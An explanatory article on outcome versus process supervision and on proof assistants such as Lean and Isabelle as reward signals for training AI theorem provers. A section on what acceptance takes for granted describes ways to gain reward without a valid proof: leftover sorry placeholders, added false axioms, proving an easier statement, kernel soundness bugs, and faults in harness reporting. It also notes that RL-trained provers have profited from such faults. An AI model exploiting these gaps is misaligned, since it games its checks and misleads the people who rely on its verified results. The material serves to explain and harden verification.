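# Proof-assistant verification as both outcome and process reward

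## Supervising answers, supervising steps, and checking proofs by machine

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs automatically. Because the check needs no human grader, it can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Several AI systems have learned to prove theorems this way. Their basic reward, the accept signal, is 1 if the proof assistant accepts the whole proof of the given statement and 0 otherwise. Researchers who train language models to reason commonly distinguish feedback on a result from feedback on the steps leading to it, but the accept signal does not fit neatly into either category.

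### Grading the answer, grading the steps

Take a school problem. A clerk packs 7 boxes with 8 pens each and then removes 6 pens. How many pens are left in the boxes? A language model answers in two steps:

1. 7 × 8 = 54
2. 54 − 6 = 50

The final answer, 50, is correct, but both steps are wrong. 7 × 8 is 56, not 54, and 54 − 6 is 48, not 50. The second error adds back the two pens that the first one lost.

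Outcome supervision is feedback on the final result alone. A grader who only compares the 50 with an answer key gives this solution full marks. Process supervision is feedback on the individual steps, so a grader using it marks the first line as a mistake. Such a judgement on a single step is called a step label. A solution that matches the answer key despite bad reasoning is a false positive of the answer check.

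Models can reach a correct answer through a false step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. The model worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied six by two to get the correct answer, 12.

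Answer keys are cheap, but step labels were expensive for a long time because a person had to read the steps. Two studies shaped how people answered the empirical question of whether step labels were worth the money.

### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of outcome and process supervision on a natural-language task. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. At the outcome end, the model saw five worked examples, wrote many solutions, and trained on those with the right final answer, repeating this over several rounds. At the process end, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. The team measured final-answer error, which is how often the answer is wrong, and trace error, which is how often the reasoning contains at least one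 wrong step when the answer is right.

They also trained reward models, which learn to score solutions. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be right. A process reward model learns from labels on each step. To create these labels, annotators read 1,560 solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the rest counted as incorrect. At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

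| Training | How one of 96 solutions is picked | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
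| Reinforcement on an outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two kinds of supervision gave similar results on final answers, although answer-only training needed one to four tokens (word fragments) of human labelling per question and imitation training needed hundreds. They differed in the reasoning, but the trace figures are noisy. For the model in the first row, the trace error is 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters saw it and 31.7% if one rater is enough. For the model in the second row, the figures are 4.8% and 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap a good deal.

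The outcome reward model was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They also warn against relying on this result outside mathematics. In a word problem, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so training on answers already discourages some wrong steps.

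Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) took up the question in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels, and found a clear advantage for step labels. They used MATH, a set of competition problems, and reward models built on GPT-4. Human labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed instead of training it by reinforcement learning. They had it write up to 1,860 solutions per problem, used a reward model to pick the best, and counted how often the pick had the right final answer. On 500 test problems, the process reward model reached 78.2%, the outcome reward model 72.4%, and a majority vote 69.6%. The process reward model's score for a solution was the product of its probabilities that each step was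 correct, which estimates the probability that the whole solution is free of errors.

As a comparison of two kinds of supervision, that result has two confounds, both of which Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. First, the training sets differed. The process model learned mostly from wrong solutions that the team had picked for being convincing, while the outcome model learned from an unselected set ten times as large. Second, grading by the answer key counted solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning as correct, so the outcome model learned from some bad labels. To separate these effects, the team trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large process model in place of human labellers. One series of small models learned from the large model's step labels, another from a single label per solution, also supplied by the large model, and a third from the answer key.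 Step labels did best. The large model's single labels came next, noticeably ahead of the answer key, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the large model's ability to mark down solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

Final-answer checking is therefore an imperfect stand-in for outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues say that MATH arguably exaggerates its false positives. They consider the large model's single label per solution a more relevant baseline, but invite readers to judge for themselves. Part of the apparent weakness of outcome supervision came from checking only final answers, and a single label per solution fixes that part if the label is based on the reasoning. The team deliberately labelled solutions only up to the first wrong step, so both kinds of feedback give the same information about a correct solution, but step labels also show where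 an incorrect one first goes wrong.

OpenAI also had a safety reason for preferring process supervision. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), its announcement of this work, argues that rewarding each correct step directly trains a model to produce a chain of thought that people endorse (a chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes in ordinary language on the way to an answer). It argues that outcome supervision may reward a process that nobody would approve of and that is harder to inspect. The announcement adds that safer methods can sometimes reduce performance, an effect called an "alignment tax", but that the tax was negative here because process supervision improved performance, at least in mathematics. It says that whether this holds elsewhere is unknown. The experiments support the claim about performance better than the one about endorsed reasoning,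 because they trained models to judge solutions without changing the model that wrote them. Uesato and colleagues make a related case, also untested in their experiments, that feedback on steps selects for steps people understand and gives a system less reason to tamper with the measurement of its results. They also caution that the reasoning a model writes down need not match the reasoning inside the network, which applies to both papers.

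### Reinforcement learning from a verifier

Training against known answers has since become standard. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the dominant recipe for training models in mathematical reasoning after their initial training on text. A verifier here is anything that scores an answer without human involvement. For word problems, it is usually a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one.

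The most common way to learn from such scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the verifier scores each one. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group average and lowers the probability of those below it. Suppose a model writes eight solutions and two are right. Right solutions score one and wrong ones zero, so the average is 0.25. Each right solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43, which gives roughly +1.7 for a right solution and −0.6 for a wrong one. This number, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.6, so a correct solution has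 a larger effect when it is rare. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

GRPO was attractive partly because it uses fewer computing resources than the older method, PPO. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer is likely to do, and measures success against that prediction. GRPO uses the group average instead.

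The outcome version of GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. In the pens solution, the tokens of "7 × 8 = 54" would get the same +1.7 as the final 50. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version, in which a reward model scores the end of each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that token onward. GRPO can therefore use either kind of supervision, and which kind a system receives depends on what the verifier checks and where in the answer the score is applied.

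A verifier that checks only final answers can reject a correct answer because of its format or accept one reached by flawed reasoning. *Where the Verifier Fails* tested checkers on answers rewritten without changing their meaning, and one checker, strip-string, wrongly rejected 4.8% of them. False positives seem to be more common. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a strong language model read the reasoning behind correct answers from three other models, and it judged between 20% and 40% of those solutions to be flawed. When they trained one model by reinforcement on final answers, its accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share of its correct solutions stayed near 30%. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because Ding and colleagues also found that many such judges object to trivial faults like an unsimplified fraction. But treating the flawed solutions as failures during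 training improved the final results on a competition benchmark, which would be surprising if the judge had mostly flagged sound solutions. The early gains came more slowly, because a model that cannot yet reason its way to an answer still learns something from correct answers reached by flawed reasoning.

An answer key can't be used to grade proofs, because a problem that begins "show that" has no final number to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary prose, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal error. They then used its grades as the reward for a second model that writes proofs. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, and human experts checked the result. When the grader was rewarded only for matching experts' grades,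 however, it could give a bad proof the right grade but cite flaws that did not exist, so Shao and colleagues added another model to check the flaws it cited. A learned grader can therefore be good enough to train a proof-writing model even though it can make mistakes.

### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof assistant checks proofs using fixed rules instead of a learned model. The user first writes a formal statement, which is the theorem written in the software's own language. Here is a short example in Lean, with its proof, stating that for every natural number n there is a larger one.

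```lean
theorem exists_larger (n : Nat) : ∃ m : Nat, n < m := by
  refine ⟨n + 1, ?_⟩
  exact Nat.lt_add_one n
```

The first line is the statement. Lean starts with one goal: given n, find an m greater than n. A goal consists of what remains to be proved and the hypotheses available. Each of the next two lines is a tactic, a command that closes a goal or turns it into other goals. The first tactic supplies n + 1 as m, which leaves the simpler goal of proving that n is less than n + 1. The second closes that goal with a fact from Lean's library, leaving none. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), which describes an early neural prover for Lean, explains that tactics are search procedures that produce much more detailed, low-level proofs that would be hard to write by hand. A small core program, the kernel, checks the detailed proof against the rules of the logic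 and rejects it if any inference is invalid.

The training loop needs little change when a proof assistant is the verifier. If a model writes eight proofs of a statement and the software accepts two, those two get the positive advantage. By the definitions above, this looks like outcome supervision, since the software gives one bit at the end for the whole proof. But the pens solution could never get that bit, because the software would reject any proof that relied on the false claim "7 × 8 = 54". A grader can check the answer to a word problem and skip the reasoning, but a formal proof is itself the answer, and the software checks every step of it, so the reward also resembles process supervision.

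## What a proof assistant checks when it accepts a proof

The Lean proof below shows that "p and q" implies "q and p" for any two propositions p and q. It is short enough to follow from its text to the point where the kernel accepts it.

```lean
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

In the statement, `Prop` is Lean's type of propositions, `∧` means "and", and `→` means "implies". Each of the four lines below it contains one tactic, and the dots mark the proofs of the two halves of "q and p".

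### From tactics to a proof term

| After this tactic | Goals that remain |
|---|---|
| (start) | p ∧ q → q ∧ p |
| `intro h` | q ∧ p, given h : p ∧ q |
| `constructor` | q, given h; and p, given h |
| `exact h.right` | p, given h |
| `exact h.left` | none |

`intro h` assumes p ∧ q and names the assumption h, leaving q ∧ p to prove. `constructor` applies the rule that a conjunction follows from its two parts, which splits the goal into q and p. `h.right` is the second part of h, a proof of q, so `exact h.right` closes the first goal. `exact h.left` closes the second in the same way.

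While the tactics run, Lean assembles a proof term, the fully explicit proof that goes to the kernel. Leaving out some details that Lean fills in, the term here is:

```lean
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

This is a function. Given two propositions and a proof h of p ∧ q, it returns a proof of q ∧ p. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a term of that type, much as 5 is a term of the type of natural numbers. An implication is then a type of functions, which turn any proof of the first proposition into a proof of the second. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the term and compares it with the type that the statement names:

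1. h has type p ∧ q, because the function declares it so.
2. `And.right` turns a proof of a conjunction into a proof of its second part, so `And.right h` has type q.
3. `And.left h` has type p for the same reason.
4. `And.intro` combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of A ∧ B. Here it receives a proof of q and then a proof of p, so the result has type q ∧ p.
5. The whole function therefore has type p ∧ q → q ∧ p, for every p and q.

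That is the type in the statement, so the kernel accepts the term. If the term had listed `And.left h` first, it would have proved p ∧ q → p ∧ q, and the kernel would have rejected it as a proof of this theorem. In other proofs, the kernel may have to unfold definitions or calculate to compare the types. For instance, it treats 2 + 2 = 4 and 4 = 4 as the same type because 2 + 2 computes to 4.

### Three ways to count the steps

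Most Lean users would not spend four tactics on this fact. Mathlib, the community's library of formal mathematics, includes an automated tactic called `tauto` for goals that follow by propositional logic:

```lean
theorem swap_and' (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  tauto
```

`tauto` takes apart the conjunctions among the hypotheses, splits the goal where it can, and looks for hypotheses that close what is left. The term it builds depends on how its search goes. A natural one for this theorem would be:

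```lean
fun p q h => And.casesOn h (fun hp hq => And.intro hq hp)
```

`And.casesOn` splits h once to get both parts, hp and hq, whereas the earlier term extracted them separately. A third version cites `And.symm`, a theorem in Lean's library that states the same result. The table counts the inferences in each version. Each use of a rule or library theorem counts as one inference, as does assuming h to prove the implication. Introducing p and q does not count.

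| Proof | Lines after the statement | Tactics | Inferences in the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four tactics above | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The same four on one line, separated by semicolons | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| `tauto`, with the term shown | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| `exact And.symm` | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four versions prove the same statement, but the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. The last row has only one inference because the count leaves out the proof of `And.symm`, which the kernel checked when the theorem was added to the library. In harder mathematics, a proof usually has more inferences than lines, and a one-line arithmetic tactic can produce a term with thousands of inferences.

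Attaching step labels to formal proofs therefore requires choosing what counts as a step. The tactic is the convenient choice in Lean, because a model writes tactics and error messages point to them. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, parse each proof into tactics and sort them by where they start in the text. A method like this gives `tauto` one label and the longer proof at least four.

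### The elaborator and the kernel

Lean's elaborator interprets the text, fills in what the writer left implicit, runs the tactics and reports errors. It also does any searching, such as when `tauto` looks for a useful hypothesis. The kernel does no searching. Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference, describes it as a minimal program that only checks proof terms. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book about the kernel, lists its main parts, including representations of expressions and declarations, and a record of what Lean has already accepted.

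This division lets people write ambitious tactics without proving them correct. Suppose a bug in `tauto` made it return the two parts of h in the wrong order. The term would have the wrong type, so the kernel would reject it. The user would lose a proof that should have worked, but Lean would not accept a false theorem.

The elaborator gives much more detailed feedback than the kernel's yes or no. Suppose a model writes `exact h.left` in both halves of the running example. `intro h` and `constructor` run as before, but the third tactic fails because it offers a proof of p where Lean needs a proof of q. A training program can collect several kinds of information from a failed attempt:

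- the position of the error in the text, which usually identifies a tactic;
- an error message, such as a mismatch between two types, an unknown name or a tactic that could not make progress;
- the unsolved goals, with their hypotheses. If the proof stopped after `exact h.right`, Lean would report that p was still to be proved, given h;
- a timeout, if Lean did not finish within the limit.

A timeout is less informative than other results, because the proof may be correct but slow to check. Kim and Yun allow 15 seconds per proof in training, so a correct proof that takes 20 seconds counts as a failure. They also use the positions of errors to reward individual tactics.

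Kim and Yun call a tactic "locally sound" if it raises no error, even if the proof as a whole fails. The term is reasonable for most such tactics, since the elaborator checks types as it goes. In the failed example, `intro h` and `constructor` correctly reduce the original goal to proving q and p. But the kernel has not accepted a complete proof containing them. Lean can put a placeholder where part of a proof is missing, and a term with a placeholder proves the statement only if someone can fill it in.

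A tactic that runs without error may also be found invalid later. Suppose the proof of `swap_and` consisted of one tactic, `exact swap_and p q`, which cites the theorem to prove itself. The tactic has the right type and closes the goal, because Lean allows a proof to refer to its own theorem for arguments by induction. Lean examines the whole declaration only after the tactic has run, and then rejects it because the argument is circular.

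### How Isabelle builds theorems

Isabelle's kernel has a different role. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022), written by Isabelle's creator, compares the two designs. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it stores the full low-level proof so that an independent program can check it later. Proof assistants based on type theory, such as Coq and Lean, routinely produce these proof objects.

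The other design takes its name from LCF, a series of proof assistants by Robin Milner in the 1970s. Milner's first version ran out of memory because it stored whole proofs, on a computer that could address little more than a megabyte. In the next version he kept the theorems and discarded the proofs. To make this safe, he turned "theorem" into a protected data type. A program can inspect or copy a value of this type, but it can create a new one only by calling the kernel's functions, and each of those functions carries out an inference rule. Simplified, the running example would go like this in such a system, with assumptions on the left of the ⊢ sign and what follows from them on the right:

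1. p ∧ q ⊢ p ∧ q, by assumption
2. p ∧ q ⊢ q, from line 1
3. p ∧ q ⊢ p, from line 1
4. p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p, from lines 2 and 3
5. ⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p, from line 4

The kernel returns each line as a theorem. Once line 4 exists, the system can discard lines 2 and 3, and a full proof term never has to exist.

The designs also treat unfinished proofs differently. Isabelle represents an unfinished proof as a theorem stating that the original goal holds if the remaining goals do, and tactics can change that theorem only through the kernel's rules. When a tactic succeeds in Isabelle, the kernel has therefore normally checked its step already, even if the proof is never completed. Lean runs the kernel's check only after it has assembled a term.

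Isabelle's design saves memory but makes independent checking harder. Paulson acknowledges that a sceptic has to trust the kernel, because the LCF design produces no certificate that another program could check. Isabelle can record proof terms on request, but it can accept a theorem without them.

### What acceptance takes for granted

Both systems can report success for a proof that does not establish what its reader thinks it does. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a sensible precaution when acceptance earns a reward, whether or not the model intends to mislead.

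One condition is that the proof contains no placeholders. Lean's `sorry` provisionally closes any goal, so a person can outline a proof first and fill in the details later. Lean compiles such a file with a warning instead of an error, so a training program that checked only for errors would count it as a success. The placeholder can also be in an earlier theorem that the proof relies on. Lean's editor still marks the later theorem as proved, with blue ticks.

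The command `#print axioms` reveals both cases by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used in earlier results it relies on. An axiom is a statement that Lean takes as given, and a placeholder appears in the list as the axiom `sorryAx`. The four-tactic proof of `swap_and` uses no axioms. Ordinary mathematics in Lean may use three standard ones, which the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* describes as known to be consistent.

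A proof must not bring in further axioms of its own. Lean lets users declare almost anything as an axiom, and a false axiom makes every statement provable. A kernel that accepts a proof based on a false axiom is still working correctly, since it only checks that the conclusion follows from what the file assumes. The same is true of Isabelle, whose implementation manual describes derivations as relative to a theory that declares its own constants and axioms.

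Some Lean tactics save time by running a calculation as compiled code and having the kernel accept the result without rechecking it. The proof's list of axioms then includes `Lean.trustCompiler`, and the compiler also has to be correct. According to the manual, this is generally trustworthy inside well-vetted tactics, but unrestricted use can produce invalid proofs.

The accepted theorem must also be the one the model was asked to prove. If a model returns a whole file, the file could contain a flawless proof of a much easier statement, such as p ∧ q → p ∧ q. Comparing the wording of the two statements is not enough, because definitions and notation elsewhere in the file affect what the words mean. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, Eric Wieser points out that identical text can produce different results in different files. Conversely, Jason Rute notes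 that tools for comparing statements may reject a proof over an extremely minor difference in syntax. Even a perfect comparison would not show whether the original formal statement faithfully expressed the problem in words.

The kernel must be sound, meaning that it accepts no invalid proof. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs within a week. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026), and Ramana Kumar found the other (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). Either bug could have let a malicious program get any theorem approved, even a false one. People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Paulson's blog, Machine Logic.

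Finally, the program around the proof assistant has to report the verdict correctly. It must check the right theorem, detect warnings about placeholders, and not treat a crash or an empty result as success. AI provers trained by reinforcement learning have benefited from faults in this chain.

### Checking the proof again

A Lean user who doubts a verdict can check the proof again, but the protection this gives depends on what the two checks share. lean4checker reads the proofs that Lean saved when it built a project and rechecks them with the kernel. This catches theorems that were added to Lean's record of theorems without a proper check, and some mistakes in how Lean keeps that record. But lean4checker uses the same kernel, so a kernel bug would affect both checks. It also has no separate copy of the intended statement to compare with the one in the file.

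Comparator, which the manual calls the gold standard, starts from a copy of the theorem statement in a file the user trusts. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what malicious code can do. It then exports the proof term, checks it outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file. The user still relies on the logic, the kernel, the sandbox and comparator itself.

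Using a second kernel reduces the dependence on a single program. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, comparator can now use a checker called nanoda alongside the official kernel. A false proof then has to pass both checkers. Nanoda is written in a different programming language and, as the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains, is implemented differently.

That is harder, but the bug Kumar discovered showed that it can happen. Comparator did not protect against this bug when it used only the official kernel. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The blog post describes how both checkers accepted the resulting proof, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which is a famous open problem about whole numbers. The bug Hulin found did not affect checking with comparator.

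Separate programs can also share a flaw because the code of one derives from the other. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete checker for Lean 4 besides the official one. It could verify all of mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. But its code derives directly from that kernel, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of the kernel's bugs.

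The Lean Kernel Arena tests about three dozen checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Version 4.35.0 of the official kernel classifies all of them correctly. Lean4Lean rejects every invalid proof but also rejects seven valid ones. Nanoda also rejects all 97 invalid proofs, but the arena records any failure of that program as a rejection, so it may not have found the fault each time. Several other checkers accept at least one invalid proof. Checking a proof with a second program can be quick, since the fastest alternative checks mathlib in about one minute of computing time, compared with 33.7 minutes for the official kernel.

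A kernel that passes all of these tests could still have a bug that none of them covers. Carneiro's project also aims to prove that the kernel is correct. Because Lean4Lean is written in Lean, people can use Lean to state and prove properties of its code, and Carneiro reports having proved parts of the kernel correct.

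## How provers are trained on the verdict, and which text it covers

A prover can run each tactic in Lean before choosing the next, which exposes a faulty tactic immediately, or it can write a whole proof and submit it once. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) calls the first design execution-guided and the second execution-agnostic. An execution-agnostic prover gets the verdict only at the end, often after thousands of words of natural-language reasoning that Lean does not check.

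### One tactic at a time

AlphaProof, a Lean prover from Google DeepMind, is execution-guided. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as inspired by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero looked at a board position and chose a move. AlphaProof looks at Lean's open goals, with their hypotheses, and chooses a tactic. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, explain how it searches for a proof:

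1. The search starts at the theorem and follows promising tactics until it reaches goals that it has not worked on yet. It prefers tactics that have done well so far but also tries some that it has rarely used.
2. A neural network proposes several tactics for these goals, and Lean runs them. A tactic that raises an error leads nowhere, while each one that succeeds produces new goals.
3. The same network estimates how many more tactics the new goals will need.
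4. The search passes this estimate back up the branch, which affects the branch it follows next time.

Some tactics leave two goals that both need a proof, as `constructor` did in the proof of `swap_and`. AlphaProof then starts with the goal it estimates to be harder.

AlphaProof's network learned first from text about mathematics and code, then from Lean proofs written by people. After that, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), it trained on every proof it found that Lean verified. The practice problems were millions of statements that another model had translated into Lean, and AlphaProof could learn from disproving a statement as well as from proving it. On the hardest problems, it kept training during the attempt by generating variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and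 learning from the ones it could solve.

Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. People translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, whereas contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours. Hubert and colleagues call this result the first medal-level performance by an AI system.

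### What a step costs

Once AlphaProof has a complete proof, its reward depends on the proof's length. Chen and Jiang give −1 as a typical reward for each tactic. Where the proof splits into branches, only the longest branch counts. The four-tactic proof of `swap_and` therefore scores −3, because `intro h` and `constructor` are followed by two branches of one tactic each. The `tauto` proof of the same theorem scores −1.

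This rule favours short proofs but, unlike a step label, doesn't distinguish good tactics from bad ones. The tactic containing the main idea adds the same penalty as a routine simplification or a pointless detour, and only the total penalty affects learning.

NanoProof, an open rebuild of AlphaProof's design, uses the same reward, minus the length of the longest branch. Lean still accepts many pointless tactics. In one run that Kripner and Straka describe as representative, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the same branch. NanoProof discards such tactics during the search. It also tries to shorten finished proofs by removing tactics and checking whether the rest still works. This worked for 59% of proofs with more than one tactic, so the per-step penalty had not been enough to keep those unnecessary tactics out.

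NanoProof trains its length estimates on how far each goal in a finished proof was from the end. In the `swap_and` example, the starting goal is three tactics away, the goal after `intro h` is two away, and the two goals after `constructor` are one away each. These distances are more detailed than a single bit for the whole proof, but they are available only after the search succeeds.

Kripner and Straka tested NanoProof on MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 formal problems drawn largely from school competitions, half of them reserved for testing. NanoProof's pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts produces an accepted proof, was 50.8%. They estimate that it used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power, but it is much weaker than AlphaProof, and they say it is not ready for IMO problems. They found that the program connecting NanoProof to Lean sometimes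 accepted invalid proofs, so they export each proof as an ordinary Lean file and check it again.

Other teams have kept the step-by-step search but started from large language models. Kripner and Straka report that the larger version of BFS-Prover-V2 scores 86.1% on MiniF2F, or 95.1% when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro does the planning.

### Writing the whole proof

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 can write a complete proof before Lean checks any of it. Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) train it with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. The reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise.

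Without Lean's replies, the model has to work out which goals remain after each tactic. If it gets this wrong early, the rest of the proof may be useless. Xin and colleagues therefore had the model practise predicting Lean's list of goals before reinforcement learning began.

A proof can lose its whole reward over a small technical error. In one example, the model has to prove that the roots of (2x + 3)(x − 4) + (2x + 3)(x − 6) = 0 add up to 7/2. It rewrites the left side as (2x + 3)(2x − 10) and correctly finds the roots −3/2 and 5. But it finishes both cases with `linarith`, a tactic that works only for ordered numbers, and the theorem is about complex numbers, which have no suitable order. Lean rejects the proof, but accepts another version that differs only in using `linear_combination` in those two places. Under GRPO, the correct factorisation gets a negative advantage in the rejected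 version and a positive one in the accepted version.

When the model can use Lean at test time, it doesn't have to start again after such an error. The program keeps the proof up to the first error, adds Lean's current list of goals as a comment, and lets the model continue from there. It can also go back to an earlier point. The search includes a bonus for reaching new goals, which encourages variety even when no proof has succeeded yet. With this search, the system reached 63.5% on MiniF2F.

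In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also wait until Lean has checked the whole proof, then give a positive reward for success and a negative one for failure. Under GRPO, this has the same effect as DeepSeek's rewards of 1 and 0. If Lean accepts two of eight proofs, rewards of 1 and −1 lower the average to −0.5 and double the standard deviation to 0.87, so the advantages are still about +1.7 and −0.6. Any two reward values give the same advantages, as long as success gets the higher one.

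Zhang and colleagues ignore Lean's warnings if the proof passes verification, because many warnings only point out redundant steps. A training program that does this needs another way to detect `sorry`.

The gains from reinforcement learning were small. On MiniF2F, with 32 attempts per problem, it raised DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 from 48.2% to 50.0%. It raised Zhang and colleagues' two versions of Leanabell-Prover from 54.9% to 56.6% and from 58.2% to 59.8%. Each gain is about four problems out of 244. The first Leanabell version, based on DeepSeek's model, had gained more from supervised training on more proofs, which raised it from 48.2% to 54.9% before reinforcement learning began.

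GRPO learns only from statements that the model proves in some attempts but not others, so Xin and colleagues kept about 4,500 such statements. Zhang and colleagues chose statements that their model proved in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts. AlphaProof and NanoProof adjust the selection during training, favouring theorems at the edge of what they can prove.

### Breaking a theorem into subgoals

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 gets more out of hard problems by dividing them into easier ones. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, ask a general language model, DeepSeek-V3, to think through a theorem in words and then write an outline of the proof in Lean. A very simple outline might look like this:

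```lean
theorem squares_nonneg (a b : ℝ) : 0 ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h₁ : 0 ≤ a ^ 2 := by sorry
  have h₂ : 0 ≤ b ^ 2 := by sorry
  exact add_nonneg h₁ h₂
```

Each `have` states an intermediate result, or lemma, and each `sorry` marks a gap. A smaller prover with 7 billion parameters then tries to fill the gaps one at a time. When proving `h₂`, it can assume `h₁`. If it fills every gap, the pieces form a complete proof of the original theorem.

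Ren and colleagues added these subgoals to the training problems, since a model may be able to prove a lemma long before it can prove the theorem. They also looked for theorems that the smaller prover couldn't prove in one go but could prove in pieces. For each, they joined the completed proof to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, producing several hundred examples of a plan followed by a proof that carries it out. The large 671-billion-parameter model learned from those examples before reinforcement learning.

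The main reward was again based on whether the proof assistant accepted the proof. In each round, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems. The finished model scored 82.4% on MiniF2F with 32 attempts per problem and 88.9% with 8,192. Ren and colleagues also report that it solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition.

The model can also write proofs without reasoning first. In that mode, it solved 73.8% of the problems with 32 attempts at each, almost nine percentage points lower than with reasoning. Reasoning lengthens the average attempt from about 760 tokens to about 6,750, but the model still solved more problems with fewer tokens when it reasoned. Thirty-two attempts with reasoning use about 216,000 tokens, while 1,024 attempts without it use about 780,000 and solved only 76.7% of the problems. Differences in training may explain part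 of the gap, because Ren and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning mode but trained the other mode to imitate accepted proofs.

Later systems solve nearly all of MiniF2F. Kripner and Straka cite 88.1% for Goedel-Prover-V2 with 32 attempts and 99.6% for Seed-Prover. They describe both as language models that write a chain of thought and have improved through reinforcement learning, and note that Seed-Prover makes heavy use of Lean's feedback. They leave open whether a small model with a good search could compete with them given the same computing power.

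All of these provers work in Lean, but the single-bit reward predates them and is also used in other systems. Xin and colleagues review earlier reinforcement learning in the proof assistants Coq and HOL4 and in E, a fully automatic prover, and say that a common reward in such work is one bit showing whether the proof is complete. Isabelle could also supply this bit.

### Giving the model Lean's error messages

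A rejected proof usually comes with an error message, which a reward of 0 leaves out. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the model read this message. The model reasons in words, writes a proof, and marks it for checking. A program runs the proof in Lean and, if Lean rejects it, adds the error message to the text. The model then continues from there with a revised proof.

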